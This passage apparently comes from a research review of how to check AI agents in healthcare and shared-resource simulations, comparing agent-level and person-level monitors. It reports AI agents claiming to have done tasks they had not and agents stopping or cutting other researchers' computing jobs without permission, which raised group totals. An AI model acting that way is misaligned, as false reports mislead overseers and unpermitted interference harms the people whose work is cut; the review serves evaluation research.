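Neither study tested a person-level monitor, because AI Consult checks one visit at a time. Their results suggest that a lower error rate per visit is weak evidence that patients are doing better. They also show how hard it would be to prove that a person-level monitor improves health. A comparison on past records needs far fewer people, but it can only show what each check finds. The trials of electronic triggers suggested that finding a problem often isn't enough to fix it.

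### Many agents in one simulated clinic

None of the studies described here evaluates several AI agents in real use by a person-level property, though such a study may exist. The nearest example is *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which simulates a fully booked clinic where urgent patients phone during the morning. To fit one in, an agent has to move another patient's routine appointment, then rebook and notify that patient.

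A case counts as a success only if the urgent patient is booked by the deadline and the displaced patient has a new appointment. An agent that books its own caller but doesn't rebook the displaced patient therefore fails, even if its conversation with the caller was perfect.

The researchers compared one agent that handled every call with teams in which each caller had a separate agent. The teams had between 17 and 52 agents, which could message one another and read shared notes. In the harder scenarios below, the facts showing that a patient's case was urgent arrived over several calls.

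| Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per caller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Many of the failures would look reasonable in a single conversation. When Sonnet 5's agents missed a deadline in these scenarios, they had usually offered the patient something else, such as a place on a waiting list or advice to go to the emergency department. Opus 5's agents more often booked the patient for a later day. Missing information explained only some of the failures. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5's teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the morning.

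Other failures left no conversation for a check that scores replies to examine. In a version where GPT-5.6-terra's agents couldn't message one another, many stopped responding, and the simulation retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. As a result, 75 calls went unanswered, including calls from at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time.

Once they knew which patients were being missed, the researchers fixed much of the problem by changing the agents' instructions. They told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on facts from other callers, such as relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Across all scenarios, Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, and Sonnet 5's from 65.3% to 91.8%. Both teams then did better than a single agent without these instructions.

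Paliskara and colleagues didn't run an agent-level check on the same conversations, so we don't know how many of the failures it would have missed. A good check might have flagged an agent sending an urgent patient to a waiting list. Adding one to the existing simulation would take little work and provide a first version of the full comparison.

### What agent-level checks find first

Agent-level checks can find faults before an AI system reaches any real patient. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as health assistants for simulated patients, which EmoAgent also used. The assistants could book appointments, handle prescriptions and arrange video consultations in a test environment. Across 1,200 scenarios, pass rates for judging urgency ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. A typical fault was booking the requested appointment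 without asking about the patient's symptoms.

The weakest models also claimed to have done things they hadn't. Even the strongest failed on clinical safety or accurate use of the software in 1–3% of cases, for instance by leaving out crisis contacts in an emergency. A developer can fix these faults and run the scenarios again the same day. A person-level monitor would need real patients to use the assistant first, and some might come to harm before it raised an alert. However, a panel of AI models did the scoring, and although its ratings were usually close to clinicians', it may overlook the same problems as the models it assesses.

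Agent-level checks are also better at finding rare, severe errors. Suppose an AI prescriber gets one drug combination wrong, and one patient in 20,000 needs that combination each year. A clinic with 5,000 patients would see such a case about once every four years, but a tester who suspects the fault can write a hundred test cases in an afternoon.

Detecting near misses is a third strength. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 responses from an earlier version of Penda's AI Consult. Doctors judged 115 (7.8%) potentially harmful, and in 67 cases the harmful advice appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

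A check that looked only for harmed patients would have found nothing wrong. But even if the follow-up missed nobody, finding no harm in 67 cases is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 4%. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations over those three months. If the reviewed cases were typical, harmful advice reached the notes in about 1,700 of them. If 1% of those patients were harmed, that would be about 17 people. Reviewers could see the danger by reading the tool's responses, without waiting to find harmed patients.

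A person-level check can also detect some near misses if its rule covers a dangerous state, such as a paracetamol overdose, rather than the final injury. It still misses any dangerous order that a pharmacist stops.

### Harm to a group

Agent-level and person-level checks can both pass while one group of people is served worse than others. Suppose a clinic must see every referred patient within 14 days. People in one district wait 13 days and everyone else waits two. Every referral letter is accurate and the clinic sees every patient on time, so neither check raises an alert. Someone has to compare the districts to find the problem.

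In their study of skin disease, Toups and colleagues found that the AI models were more likely to be all correct or all wrong on photographs of darker skin than of lighter skin, while the dermatologists showed no such difference. Neither one patient's record nor one model's accuracy can reveal this pattern.

A shared resource can also be wasted without anyone losing something they were individually owed. In another simulation by Paliskara and colleagues, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run computing jobs overnight. They shared a budget too small for all the jobs, so someone had to decide which mattered most. Opus 5 completed work worth 64% of the best possible total when one agent served everyone, but only 30% when each researcher had a separate agent. Sonnet 5's results fell from 32% to 12%.

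In the larger teams, most agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5's agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, a pattern similar to the diffusion of responsibility in coding teams. No researcher had a right to any particular share of the budget, so nothing would have violated a person-level rule. The loss is visible only in the total value of the finished work.

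A group total can hide harm to individuals. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other researchers' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5's agents did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5's never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved a higher total than runs of the same scenario without it, so judging agents by the total alone would usually favor the ones that interfered with other people's work.

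Agents can also harm a group without interfering with each other directly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents received the same traffic warning and chose a route. Avoiding the road is sensible for one driver, but when many agents do it, they crowd the alternative. In mixed groups with a high share of agents, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. A test of one agent's choice would miss this delay because it depends on how many others choose the same road.
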